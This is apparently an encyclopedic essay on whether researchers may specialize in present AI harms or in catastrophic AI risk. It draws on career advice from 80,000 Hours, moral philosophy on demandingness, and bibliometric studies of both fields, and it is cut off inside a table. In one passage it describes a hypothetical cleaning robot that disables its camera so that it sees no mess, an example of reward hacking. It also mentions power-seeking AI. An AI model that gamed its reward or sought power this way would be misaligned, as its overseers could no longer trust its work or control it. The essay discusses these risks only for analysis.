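# The ethics of specializing in present AI harms or in catastrophic AI risk

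## The two fields and the moral question about dividing work between them

AI ethics work is research and advocacy on the harms of AI systems that companies and governments already use, such as discrimination, surveillance and decisions that nobody has to answer for. Catastrophic risk work, often called AI safety, is research and advocacy on the chance that AI will cause mass death, a permanent loss of human control or some comparable disaster. Many people and organizations specialize, which means they give nearly all of their effort to one of these fields. This raises a moral question because the hours and money they spend on one kind of harm could have gone to the other.

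An AI ethics researcher might test whether a bank's model offers a woman a lower credit limit than a man with identical qualifications. Others in the field campaign on behalf of workers. Shaastra, a magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, reported that the Data Labelers Association in Kenya seeks better treatment for data annotators, who tag the text and images that AI systems learn from.

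Catastrophic risk work has its researchers and campaigners too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, has argued for years that AI more capable than any human would be lethal if anyone built it with present techniques. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out that case in *The Problem* and called human extinction the expected outcome. On 28 February 2026, the campaign group PauseAI and its allies led a march of more than 300 people past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, demanding that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause in developing advanced systems (PauseAI, 2026).

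### Where the two fields came from

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies shape their technologies. The field's two main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both began in 2018. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), catastrophic risk work has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of its newest research appears as preprints and blog posts.

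That second tradition began with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who co-founded MIRI. Bostrom argued that superintelligent AI could turn out so well or so badly that research on giving it the right goals had to come before anyone built it. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic and believed that nobody would be able to control a superintelligence built by current methods, and that humanity would die out. In 2016 a group of machine learning researchers turned the worry into an engineering agenda in the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which used a cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (a negative side effect), or switch off its own camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It might need more supervision than its owner has time to give (scalable oversight), mop an electrical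 socket while experimenting (safe exploration), or carry habits from an office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

None of these accidents threatens humanity. Roytburg and Miller nonetheless connect the agenda to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The broken vase resembles, on a small scale, the harm done by Bostrom's imagined AI, which pursues the making of paperclips at everyone's expense. The agenda also shows how the two fields' methods differ. If a hiring model ranked women below equally good men, an engineer in the "Concrete Problems" tradition would look for a badly specified objective. An AI ethics researcher would ask whose past decisions produced the training records and who chose the objective. That researcher would be more likely to propose regulation, or giving job applicants a say in the design, than a change to the code alone.

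The names of the fields are disputed. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, object to calling one side "ethics" because the wish to protect future generations is also an ethical view. They object to calling the other "safety" because a biased system used by police is a safety matter for the people it misidentifies. The older labels "near-term" and "long-term" have held up less well. "Near-term" is a poor fit for discrimination, which will not end soon. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposed dropping both labels because forecasts had shortened. In 2020 the most respected estimate put transformative AI about three decades away, and by 2024 many estimates were under ten years. In 2025 Bensinger and colleagues would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. *Measuring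 the Machine* (2026) keeps "AI ethics" and "AI safety" only "for the sake of convenience", and notes that some people count alignment, the effort to fit AI to human values, as a third camp.

Some people work in both fields. In the sample of conference papers that Roytburg and Miller studied, about half of the authors with two or more papers had a mixed record, at least by a count of keywords. The split can be uneven, as it was for Häggström, a mathematician who aspired for years to work in both fields. He reports that his part in ethics was mostly teaching and committee work, while his research was on catastrophic risk. Specialization is a matter of degree, and a person can drift into it without deciding that the other harms matter less.

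### How the split stands in 2026

PauseAI organised the London march with partners including Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns on the harms AI already does. Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI Global, told the marchers that they had come with different concerns ("safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art, human dignity") but had all concluded that AI development should slow down, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*

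In American politics the alliance is less even. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, a spring 2026 account of the factions, starts with a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would ban new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share out its economic gains and keep it from raising electricity prices. Sanders discussed human extinction at length when he presented the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez applied the word "existential" to deepfakes, immigration enforcement and electricity costs. The newsletter calls catastrophic risk "a very junior partner" in the movement against AI, because environmental and labour groups bring bigger lobbies and more voters.

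Many members of that movement belong to neither field. In an interview with the podcast host Qureshi, recorded in June 2026, the writer Jasmine Sun described "AI populists", who see AI as another way for corporate elites to gather power at everyone else's expense. On the right, The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes critics who worry about lost jobs, an unaccountable elite and the effects on children and local communities. So people outside both fields may still raise concerns about a harm that both neglect, which matters when judging what the specialists have left undone.

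The old argument between the fields also continues. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX urged a slowdown in AI development because of the danger to humanity. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such warnings a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. A month later Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered critics who see the warnings as a scheme to help the companies. Alexander cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The survey is good evidence that the worry is sincere and reaches well beyond the companies, but it does not answer Lennard's criticism, which explicitly holds whatever the executives believe.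 That criticism is aimed at billionaires with products to sell, so it does not settle whether a university researcher with no such interest is wrong to study only catastrophes.

Some climate researchers study this decade's heat waves and others model the worst cases for later decades, and the journalist Kelsey Piper observed in Vox that they seldom condemn each other for it. She thought AI research could be just as peaceable. The comparison answers one objection to specialization, because it shows that people can divide a subject between present and future harm without treating each other as enemies.

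Climate researchers have an advantage, though, because the same gases cause present and future warming, so cutting emissions helps with both. Hardly anyone in the profession thinks the other half is studying something imaginary. In AI, by contrast, Bristow and colleagues identify the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as one of the root disagreements between the camps. Someone who puts that likelihood near zero will see money for catastrophic risk work as wasted, and appealing to a division of labour won't change their mind. In climate policy, as distinct from climate research, opinions sorted into two hostile camps and the hostility damaged the collective response, which Bristow and colleagues treat as a warning.

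Civility between the two fields would not solve every problem either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe an arrangement they call compartmentalized coexistence, in which one group works on fairness, the other works on alignment, and neither asks how the two interact. The groups don't attack each other, but problems that lie between the fields can go unattended because each group assumes they belong to the other.

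### A person, a field and an institution

A person, a field, or an institution can specialize, and a good reason for one of these to do so may be a bad reason for another.

A person has one career and a limited set of skills. Someone who has spent ten years learning to test models for dangerous capabilities would be a beginner at discrimination law and might do little good there. This is a real excuse for an individual to specialize, but it doesn't justify the overall division of work that results when everyone relies on it. A hundred researchers might face two harms that each need about fifty of them. If all hundred reason soundly that their own skills fit catastrophic risk slightly better, nobody works on discrimination. Each choice looks defensible by itself, but together they make discrimination a neglected concern, meaning a serious harm that receives less total effort than it warrants.

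A field is harder to blame because nobody runs it. It consists of authors, reviewers, conference organisers and hiring committees who make many small decisions. The usual defence of its narrowness is that people who share methods can check one another's work, whereas a reviewer who can judge a statistical test for bias may not be able to judge an argument about superintelligence. This defence doesn't apply to a researcher who is competent at both. It also doesn't excuse the organisers if they turn away papers that need both kinds of reviewer.

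A foundation or government institute can choose what it covers and can usually hire more people, so it can't justify covering only one kind of harm by saying, as an individual can, that it has time for only one career. It may have a different excuse, such as a charter or the terms of a gift, and that excuse may also cover its employees. It doesn't cover the people who wrote the charter, since they chose to make it narrow. Much also depends on who else could do the work. A cancer specialist who never treats burns does nothing wrong, but if the only hospital in a region closed its burns ward because cancer kills more people, it would need a better reason than the specialist has. The same is true of a public body that alone has the legal power to inspect AI companies.

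### What a specialist may owe

The moral question is whether specialists may focus narrowly, on what conditions, and what duties remain if they do. A narrow focus may be permissible only if, for instance, other people are attending to the harms left aside. Even a specialist who meets every condition may still have some duty regarding those harms. For example, an engineer who tests a model for knowledge of biological weapons might happen to notice that it marks down job applications with African names. The engineer need not change careers but should probably tell someone.

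Moral philosophers distinguish a duty to help from a duty not to harm. A duty to help requires a person to prevent or relieve harm to others, as when a passer-by calls an ambulance for a stranger who has collapsed. A duty not to harm requires a person not to make others worse off, for example by driving home drunk.

Seventeenth-century natural law writers such as Samuel Pufendorf used the other distinction, between perfect and imperfect duties, and Immanuel Kant later made it famous. A perfect duty specifies what a person must do and for whom. For example, someone who borrows twenty pounds from a friend until Friday must repay the friend in full by then. An imperfect duty lets a person choose when, how and whom to help. The standard example is giving to charity, since a donor who supports a hospice does not wrong an animal shelter by giving it nothing. But someone who passes up every chance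 to help, always reasoning that there will be another, has broken the duty.

The two distinctions overlap but are not the same. Duties not to harm are mostly perfect. A driver, for example, may not choose which pedestrians to avoid hitting. Duties to help are mostly imperfect, but a passer-by who is alone with a collapsed stranger has almost no latitude about whether to help.

Whether specializing is ethical depends largely on what kind of duty a specialist has regarding the harms they leave aside. A university researcher who studies loss of control, and had no part in making a discriminatory hiring model, owes the rejected applicants at most a share of a general duty to help, and may meet that duty by helping elsewhere. But the company that sold the model has wronged particular people, and it can't make up for that by funding research on catastrophes.

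Critics of catastrophic risk work often argue that attention to AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms. If this distraction argument is right, the researcher's moral position is somewhat closer to the company's, and the researcher may be harming the applicants rather than only failing to help them. Winning a grant that a colleague also wanted wrongs nobody, but persuading the public that the colleague's subject is trivial, when it isn't, plausibly does wrong someone. The same complaint would apply to an AI ethics researcher who did this to catastrophic risk work.

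Three kinds of argument bear on how much latitude specialists have. According to the demandingness objection, a moral principle must be mistaken if following it requires too much sacrifice, as a duty to work on every serious harm surely would. A second kind draws on the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of an institutional division of labour, in which individuals may pursue their own aims within fair rules as long as institutions keep the background conditions just. Arguments from collective duty start from what people owe together, so what each person must do depends on what the others are already doing.

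## One person's career: the adviser 80,000 Hours narrows to advanced AI

80,000 Hours is a charity that gives free career advice to people who want to do good. Its name refers to the rough number of hours in a working life. It has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also covered careers in many other areas. 80,000 Hours and Bowerman (2025) announced a narrower strategy on 20 March 2025 in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work employers pay for.

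The staff thought it plausible that companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. Fairly few people were working on the dangers. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms, so people who entered the field soon could still influence them. The charity has since changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade" in the announcement on its website, 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). In a note, it explains that it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

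Existing articles and podcasts on other problems would stay online with less promotion, and the charity would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. The job board would keep listing other roles but set a higher bar for them. The staff treated jobs and articles differently because adding a listing takes almost nothing away from the AGI work, while an article on another subject takes the place of one on AGI. 80,000 Hours admitted that the areas it was leaving would be "more neglected" and welcomed new projects to fill the gap. It also said that not everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI.

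AI ethics work fits awkwardly into this plan. The staff choose what to work on by asking "How much does this work help make AI go better?" rather than how closely a subject relates to AI. An article on biased hiring software would probably have to help with the arrival of AGI to be worth their time, even though it would be about AI.

The charity expected disagreement from people who thought AGI was further off or less dangerous, and from people who wanted an adviser that covered many causes, regardless of their views on AI. Both kinds of critic appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Some readers liked the new work but wanted a sister organization to do it, so that a smaller version of the old service could keep the name and the trust it had earned. Others worried that the charity's reputation would suffer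 if AI became impressive but stalled before it transformed the world. One asked the charity to promise publicly that it would return to other causes if the forecasts proved wrong.

The strategy was still in force in May 2026. 80,000 Hours (2026) listed AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power and AI-enabled biological risks among the problems it works on, and judged such problems the most pressing "by a considerable margin". It also said it would change course if it stopped believing that. One of its reasons is that only a few thousand people work on these dangers, compared with millions on conventional social issues. That comparison does little to help someone choose between catastrophic risk work and AI ethics work, because the millions are mostly people such as teachers, nurses and aid workers, and hardly any of them do AI ethics work such as auditing hiring models.

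### Singer's principle and the demandingness objection

Suppose Ana, a 28-year-old statistician, reads this advice while considering two job offers. One is to audit hiring models for discrimination, and the other is to test advanced models for signs that they might escape human control. She could also stay in advertising, where she earns more. Is she free to choose?

The best-known argument that she isn't comes from Peter Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Singer starts from the claim that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. He adds the principle that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. A man who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond must wade in, because the child's life matters far more than his clothes. The principle makes no exception for distance, so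 a child abroad matters as much as the child in the pond. It also applies no matter how many other people could help, so if they do nothing, a donor must give more than a fair share. Since well-off people can prevent deaths by giving to relief agencies, Singer concludes that they must keep giving until a further gift would mean sacrificing something about as important as what it prevents.

The same reasoning applies to Ana's working hours. By taking the more useful AI job, she would give up some income, perhaps some enjoyment, and the good she could have done in the other job. If the more useful job prevents far more harm, none of these losses is comparable, and she must take it. She has a free choice only if the two jobs would prevent about the same amount of harm. A person who obeys the principle will usually specialize, because full-time work on the best option does more than dabbling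 in several, but she can't choose her specialty by taste.

Many people feel that this can't be right, and the demandingness objection turns the feeling into an argument. If Singer's principle were true, almost everyone with a comfortable income would be acting wrongly almost all the time, for instance by learning the piano when they could be earning money for famine relief. But people who learn the piano aren't acting wrongly, so the principle is false. The objection is that each person has her own life to lead, yet under the principle every spare hour belongs to whoever needs it most. Whether people would obey the principle is a separate question, since people break plenty of sound moral rules.

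Samuel Scheffler gave this thought a more exact form in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). Consequentialism is the view that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. Scheffler proposed a prerogative to depart from it, which lets each person give her own interests and projects extra weight, by some multiple *M*. In simplified form:

*Ana may decline the best option if (what others lose) ≤ M × (what the best option would cost her).*

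If *M* is 100, Ana may refuse to give up one year of healthy life as long as other people lose no more than 100 such years. Nobody has a good way to set *M*. Pummer observed in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016) that the prerogative would make even a terrible sacrifice obligatory if the sacrifice did enough good. This seriously limits its use as an argument against catastrophic risk work, where people talk about millions of deaths.

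Someone who thinks of helping as an imperfect duty doesn't need a multiple. On this view Ana must help enough over her life, but she may choose whom to help. Pummer challenged the idea in *Prudence-based permitting reasons and compensated altruism* (2025) with the case of a man drowning thousands of miles away. Ana can press a button that puts a life buoy within his reach. Others could press it too, but she knows they won't. It is hard to believe that she may leave the button alone because she helped somebody last week. Pummer concludes that there is a strong reason to help each distant stranger, and that Ana need not spend her whole life acting on these reasons because small sacrifices add up over the years. I find the first claim hard to resist.

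Other philosophers accept the high demands. Shelly Kagan asks why, if Ana may decline to save a stranger to avoid a loss to herself, she may not also harm a stranger to avoid the same loss. Nearly everyone thinks she may not, so defenders of a prerogative need a further reason to treat the two cases differently. In *Against Moderate Morality*, Berkey (2012) argues from beliefs that defenders of moderate demands already hold: that everyone's interests matter equally from an impartial point of view, and so that a just society would give everyone at least a sufficient minimum. If people together have an obligation to end injustice, as Berkey holds, then well-off people owe far more than they now give, even within one rich country. Berkey rejects the reply that the very rich, or institutions alone, can carry the burden.

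These arguments weaken the demandingness objection. The objection depends on our confidence that comfortable lives are morally acceptable, and the people who feel that confidence mostly live comfortably themselves. A lenient rule also burdens whoever goes without help. But Berkey's argument is about poverty, where people can roughly agree on a minimum. It applies fairly well to unjust hiring decisions and less well to a disaster whose probability is disputed.

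### Free to refuse, but not to choose

Suppose the demandingness objection succeeds anyway, and Ana may stay in advertising. It seems to follow that she may take either AI job, since both are more than she owes. Pummer and Joe Horton independently argued that the matching assumption about charity is false, namely that someone who may give nothing may instead give to whichever charity they like. Pummer has put this assumption to at least 300 people and estimates that about half found it plausible.

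*All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer 2019) discusses Horton's case, in which two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing your arms, or save both by making the same sacrifice. Doing nothing is permissible, because losing your arms would be a terrible sacrifice. But saving only one child seems wrong, and the sacrifice can't justify it, because saving both would require no more.

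This obligation is conditional. You needn't help, but if you do, you must help where it does much more good for no extra sacrifice. Specialists will find this harder to answer than Singer's principle, because they can't object that it is too demanding. A donor might not have to give away $40,000. But in a common example that Pummer cites, that sum could either train one guide dog for a blind person in the United States or pay for surgery that reverses the effects of trachoma, an eye disease, in 2,000 people in Africa. If the donor cares equally about both, the guide dog looks like the wrong choice.

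A small extra sacrifice doesn't remove the obligation either. Pummer imagines that you can lose an arm to save one stranger, or lose an arm and get a mild sore throat to save a hundred. Saving only one to avoid the sore throat still seems wrong. The obligation becomes less plausible as the extra sacrifice grows. Pummer also allows that you may give to a cause close to your heart when another would do only slightly more good.

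McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, replied that giving to charity differs from these rescues in the order of events. In a case of Kagan's, someone enters a burning building, finds a child and a caged bird, and can carry out only one. She must take the child. According to McMahan, this is because she has already run the risk, so saving the child requires little further sacrifice. In a variant, the child is near one entrance and the bird near another, and there is time to use only one. A bird lover who runs in to save the bird hasn't passed up a chance to save the child without risk, because she would have had to run the risk to reach the child too. Most donors are in her position, because they choose the charity before they part with the money.

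Ana has two offers and no contract, so she too is still outside the building. But suppose that in five years she has a university post with a modest salary and can choose her own projects. She will already have given up the advertising income, so if a study of discrimination and a study of loss of control would take her the same effort, she can no longer use that sacrifice to justify picking the less useful one. McMahan's reply therefore gives people more freedom when they enter a field than when they have a secure job in it.

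McMahan admits that it seems counterintuitive to let the rescuer choose the bird's entrance. The order of events does seem a weak reason to leave a child to burn.

Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, objects instead to Pummer and Horton's starting point, which treats doing the most good as the default and personal sacrifice as an excuse for doing less. Sinclair calls this "half-hearted" non-consequentialism. A wholehearted version starts from the claims that particular people have on one another. The second child has a claim on a rescuer who could save both children at the same personal sacrifice. The people Ana might help in a career may have no such claim on her, in which case she wrongs none of them by helping others. Sinclair also doubts that we must always help the larger number when claims conflict.

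Sinclair's reply would give Ana a good deal of freedom. An applicant whom a hiring model unfairly rejects has a claim against the employer, but it is much less obvious that he has one against a statistician who has never heard of him. The case of the drowning man and the button is a problem for this view, though, because the man does seem to have a claim on Ana, who has never heard of him either.

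### The all or nothing problem

In the children's case, if doing nothing is permissible and saving only one child is wrong, then a person who refuses to save both apparently ought to save neither. Horton called this the all or nothing problem. Nobody should want Ana to stay in advertising rather than audit hiring models, but the same reasoning would require it if she refused to work on catastrophic risk, where she could do much more good for the same sacrifice.

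Horton's solution is that a person's duty depends on what she is willing to sacrifice. If she is willing to lose her arms to save one child, she can't cite that loss as a reason not to save both, so she must save both. If she won't, she should at least save one. Pummer objects that on this view nobody goes beyond duty in making a sacrifice, because anyone who makes it was willing to and therefore had to. The view also seems to require less of selfish people than of generous ones.

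Pummer's solution is that you ought to save both children or neither, but if you are not going to save both, you may save one. McMahan suggests that saving one might be wrong without being impermissible, but doubts that this is coherent. Pummer's solution seems better because it lets us criticize the lesser choice without telling anyone to abandon a child. On this view, a critic may tell Ana that she chose the less useful field, but not that she should have chosen neither.

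### What each job would cost Ana

The conditional obligation applies only if the two jobs require about the same sacrifice from Ana. Both are desk jobs with data and software, so the pay and hours may well be close. But if she would need two years of study to test advanced models, those years count as part of the sacrifice. Aptitude matters separately, because she would prevent less harm in a job she did badly, however little she sacrificed to take it.

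Conviction is easy to misjudge because the word can mean caring about a cause or believing a claim. Ana may care about victims of discrimination, perhaps because a bank's model once turned down her mother. Giving up that work would then be a real loss to her, which counts as a sacrifice. Or she may be convinced that AI catastrophe is very unlikely, which is a belief about how much good the other job would do. If the belief is mistaken, she has misjudged the benefit. Even if it is correct, it isn't a sacrifice, so she can't claim extra freedom because of it.

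The difference between the two lives may matter even when neither is worse for Ana. In *Prudence-based permitting reasons and compensated altruism*, Pummer considers a choice between music and medicine. Medicine would save many lives and leave you better off overall, but you are still permitted to choose music. Pummer attributes this to a permission to decide which valuable things fill your life, which grows stronger the more the options differ. The permission would be strong for a choice between music and medicine but weak for one between the violin and the viola. Ana's jobs fall somewhere between these pairs. They are close to violin and viola if she would do statistics at a screen in both. The permission is stronger if one job means working with rejected applicants and their lawyers and the other means running experiments inside an AI company.

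Muñoz, reviewing Pummer's 2023 book *The Rules of Rescue*, questions whether this needs a separate kind of permission. Giving up one way of life for another might itself count as a sacrifice, even for someone who ends up better off. Either way, Ana has some latitude, and more if the jobs would give her very different lives.

The figures here are invented for illustration. Over ten years, Ana's audits would spare 400 out of 10,000 applicants a wrongful rejection. If each rejection is as bad as losing three months of healthy life, she would save 100 healthy years. In the other job, she would slightly lower the chance of a disaster that would kill ten million people, each losing 40 years of life, for a total of 400 million years. Either job would leave her worse off than working in advertising, by the equivalent of 5 healthy years. If *M* is 100, Scheffler's prerogative permits her to refuse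 a job as long as others lose no more than 500 healthy years as a result.

| How much Ana lowers the chance of disaster | Expected years saved by catastrophic risk work | Years saved by AI ethics work | What she may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 40 | 100 | Stay in advertising or take the AI ethics job |
| 1 in 1 million | 400 | 100 | Stay in advertising or take the catastrophic risk job |
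| 1 in 100,000 | 4,000 | 100 | Take the catastrophic risk job |

In the middle row, taking the AI ethics job would lose 300 years for others and spare Ana no sacrifice. Suppose instead that the catastrophic risk job would demand a greater sacrifice from her, because she would have to retrain and leave a cause she loves. With *M* at 100, if the extra sacrifice equals one healthy year, it excuses a loss of only 100 years, so taking the AI ethics job is still wrong. If it equals three healthy years, it excuses the full 300, and she may take the AI ethics job.

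The answer changes completely if the figure in the first column changes by a factor of ten, and nobody can measure it that precisely. Averaging the rows doesn't make Ana free to choose either job. If she thinks the top two rows equally likely, catastrophic risk work saves 220 years on average and still comes out ahead. She is free to choose only if the uncertainty is so deep that the two jobs can't be ranked. Pummer accepts that this can happen with charities, where there may be a group of good options and no best one. That seems to describe Ana's position better than any row of the table, though someone who trusts rough estimates will disagree.

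The table also adds up tiny chances across millions of people, which some philosophers reject. Muñoz describes a view on which we should compare what each person stands to gain at the moment of choice, and no number of tiny claims can outweigh a very large one. In the middle row, each applicant gains on average about four days of healthy life from Ana's audits. Each possible victim of the disaster gains about 20 minutes. Four days is not a very large claim, so the view may not settle her choice, but it does mean she can't assume that the larger total must win.

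So the demandingness objection can excuse Ana for staying in advertising, unless the stakes are enormous. It can also excuse her for taking the less useful AI job if the more useful one would require a much greater sacrifice. But it can't excuse choosing on a whim between two jobs she would like equally when she has good reason to think one would do far more good.

A field or a government can make little use of this objection. It protects a person who has one life and wants some of it for herself, whereas a field can recruit other people. A government has a limited budget, but when it spends money on one harm, the people who lose are those it might have helped with another, and they need a reason why they come second. Taxpayers make a sacrifice and may object that a tax is too high. Once they have paid it, however, their sacrifice is the same whichever harm the government spends it on, which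 puts the government in the position of the rescuer who is already inside the building.

80,000 Hours argues that its small staff will do the most good by concentrating on AGI, not that covering other problems would be too great a sacrifice. It also argues that other organizations can advise on those problems, which depends on who those organizations are. The announcement named Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, another careers adviser, but no adviser that specializes in AI ethics work.

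## Two research literatures that rarely meet

80,000 Hours leaves other problems to other organizations, and a specialist may likewise leave other harms to other researchers. This is safer when the two groups know each other's work, because each can then notice what nobody is doing and learn from the other. Two studies measure the contact between ethics research and safety research. Both count much ordinary engineering as safety research, such as training a model on mislabelled data, so their results cover more than work on catastrophic risk.

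### Who writes with whom

In December 2025 Roytburg and Miller reported on who writes papers together. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics or security, covering 2020 to 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "predictive policing". They then used a language model to discard papers that were about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its matches came from one list. Only 9.5% had matches from both.

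Roytburg and Miller then took the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and drew a link between any two who had written together. They found that 83.1% of all links stay within a field. The rate is 73.5% for links involving safety researchers and 68.2% for those involving ethics researchers. The total is higher than both because a link between the fields lowers both fields' rates but counts only once in the total. For example, all three percentages would result if, out of 1,000 links, 469 joined two safety authors, 362 joined two ethics authors, and 169 joined one of each. Researchers do tend to write within their own field, but 83.1% makes the tendency sound stronger than it is, because about half of the links would have stayed within a field even if the same authors had picked partners without regard to field.

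About 51% of these authors have mixed records, but the three percentages fit together only if every link joins two people who are each counted in one field or the other. Roytburg and Miller therefore appear to have either left the mixed authors out at this step or assigned each of them to a field. If they left them out, the 83.1% describes only specialists and omits the people most likely to connect the fields.

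On the other hand, the keywords probably make too many authors look mixed. The safety list includes "explainability", "testing" and "validation", so someone with five papers on racial bias could count as mixed because one of them mentions validation. When Roytburg and Miller tested the keyword search on papers they had labelled by hand, its false-positive rate was 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model removed most of the irrelevant papers, but Roytburg and Miller still used the keywords to assign each remaining paper to a field.

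Roytburg and Miller's other main finding is that a small group of researchers connects the two fields. Two researchers who have never written together may still be linked by a chain of co-authors, and the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers. (The paper's summary attributes this to 5% of papers, but the table counts authors.) They infer that the exchange between the fields would collapse without these few people.

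Their own control test undercuts this. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random and left the network unchanged, the top 5% still carried 86.4% of the chains. Nearly all the concentration therefore comes from a few people with very many co-authors, whatever their field. After they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share fell to 50.8% with the real labels and 47.5% with the shuffled ones, so the links between the fields don't look especially fragile.

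The distances between researchers also don't clearly show a split. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. That gap is real, but the figure for pairs of ethics researchers is even lower, at 15.0%, so by this measure ethics researchers are farther from one another than they are from safety researchers.

### Who discusses whose ideas

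In a study that first appeared in March 2026 and has since been revised, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh asked whether authors in AI ethics and AI safety discuss each other's field at all. They collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES. The 1,780 safety papers, which include preprints, come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

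A language model read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement measures how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. Integration measures how far it combines both fields' concerns in one framework. The four modes combine a high (3 or 4) or low (1 or 2) score on each measure. The table omits 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

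| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What it means | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Authors keep to their own field | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | Authors put both fields' concerns side by side without discussing where they conflict | 72 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Authors try to discredit the other field | 32 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Authors set out the disagreements and look for work the fields can share | 59 |

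By this measure, 95.4% of the papers count as disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage with the other side, but their scoring method can't identify a refusal. A paper scores low if it never mentions the other field, which is true of 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers. "Silent" would be a better word for most of these papers. Researchers who show that a hospital's model misses skin cancer on dark skin aren't refusing to engage with AI safety just because they don't mention superintelligence.

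The scoring has weaknesses too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked it by scoring 272 papers themselves and calculating Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was initially a modest 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their scores if persuaded, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures are therefore not an independent check.

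They also concentrated on the 172 papers that the model had first placed in the three rare modes, and sampled only 100 of the papers it had classified as disengaged. If 2% of the disengaged papers were really bridging papers, there would be about 67 more bridging papers, which would more than double the total of 59. Over 93% of all the papers would still be disengaged. The finding that most papers are disengaged is therefore fairly secure, but the counts for the rare modes are not.

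With that caution, the small groups of papers differ between the fields. Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. Some of these researchers argue that worries about loss of control assume abilities that real systems often lack, and others make the distraction argument. Safety researchers wrote 38 of the 59 bridging papers, but also 48 of the 72 that mention both sets of concerns without connecting them. Confrontational papers are rare in both fields, at about 1.5% of the ethics papers and 0.3% of the safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that their data may miss what researchers write on social media and online forums, where the tone may well be harsher.

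### How far apart other fields are

Neither study compares ethics and safety with any other pair of fields, so the studies can show that ethics and safety researchers work mostly apart, but not that this separation is unusual. Most papers on heart disease don't discuss cancer, and cardiologists mostly write with other cardiologists, but nobody concludes from this that medicine has split. A fair test would apply the same methods to another pair of neighbouring subjects, perhaps privacy and computer vision.

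The two literatures may also be getting closer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the language of the two sets of papers year by year and found that it grew more similar, mainly because the safety papers came to resemble the ethics papers. They warn that AI writing tools may explain part of this by making all scientific prose sound alike.

### Why researchers might do better to divide

Some separation may even be useful. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by using X-ray images or by guessing and building models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so every chemist sensibly chooses X-rays. But then nobody tries model-building, which is also promising, and if only that method would have worked, they never find the structure.

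Suppose there are ten researchers. If *n* of them use method A, it succeeds with probability 0.8*n*/(*n* + 2). If *m* of them use method B, it succeeds with probability 0.5*m*/(*m* + 2). Each new researcher helps less than the one before, and A is better than B for any given number of people. Suppose also that the success of one method doesn't affect the chances of the other. Kitcher made the algebra easier by assuming that both methods could never succeed, which wouldn't fit these numbers. The community succeeds if either method does:

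*Chance of success = 1 − (chance that A fails) × (chance that B fails)*

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance A succeeds | Chance B succeeds | Chance at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.655 | 0.167 | 0.712 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.622 | 0.300 | 0.736 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.571 | 0.357 | 0.724 |

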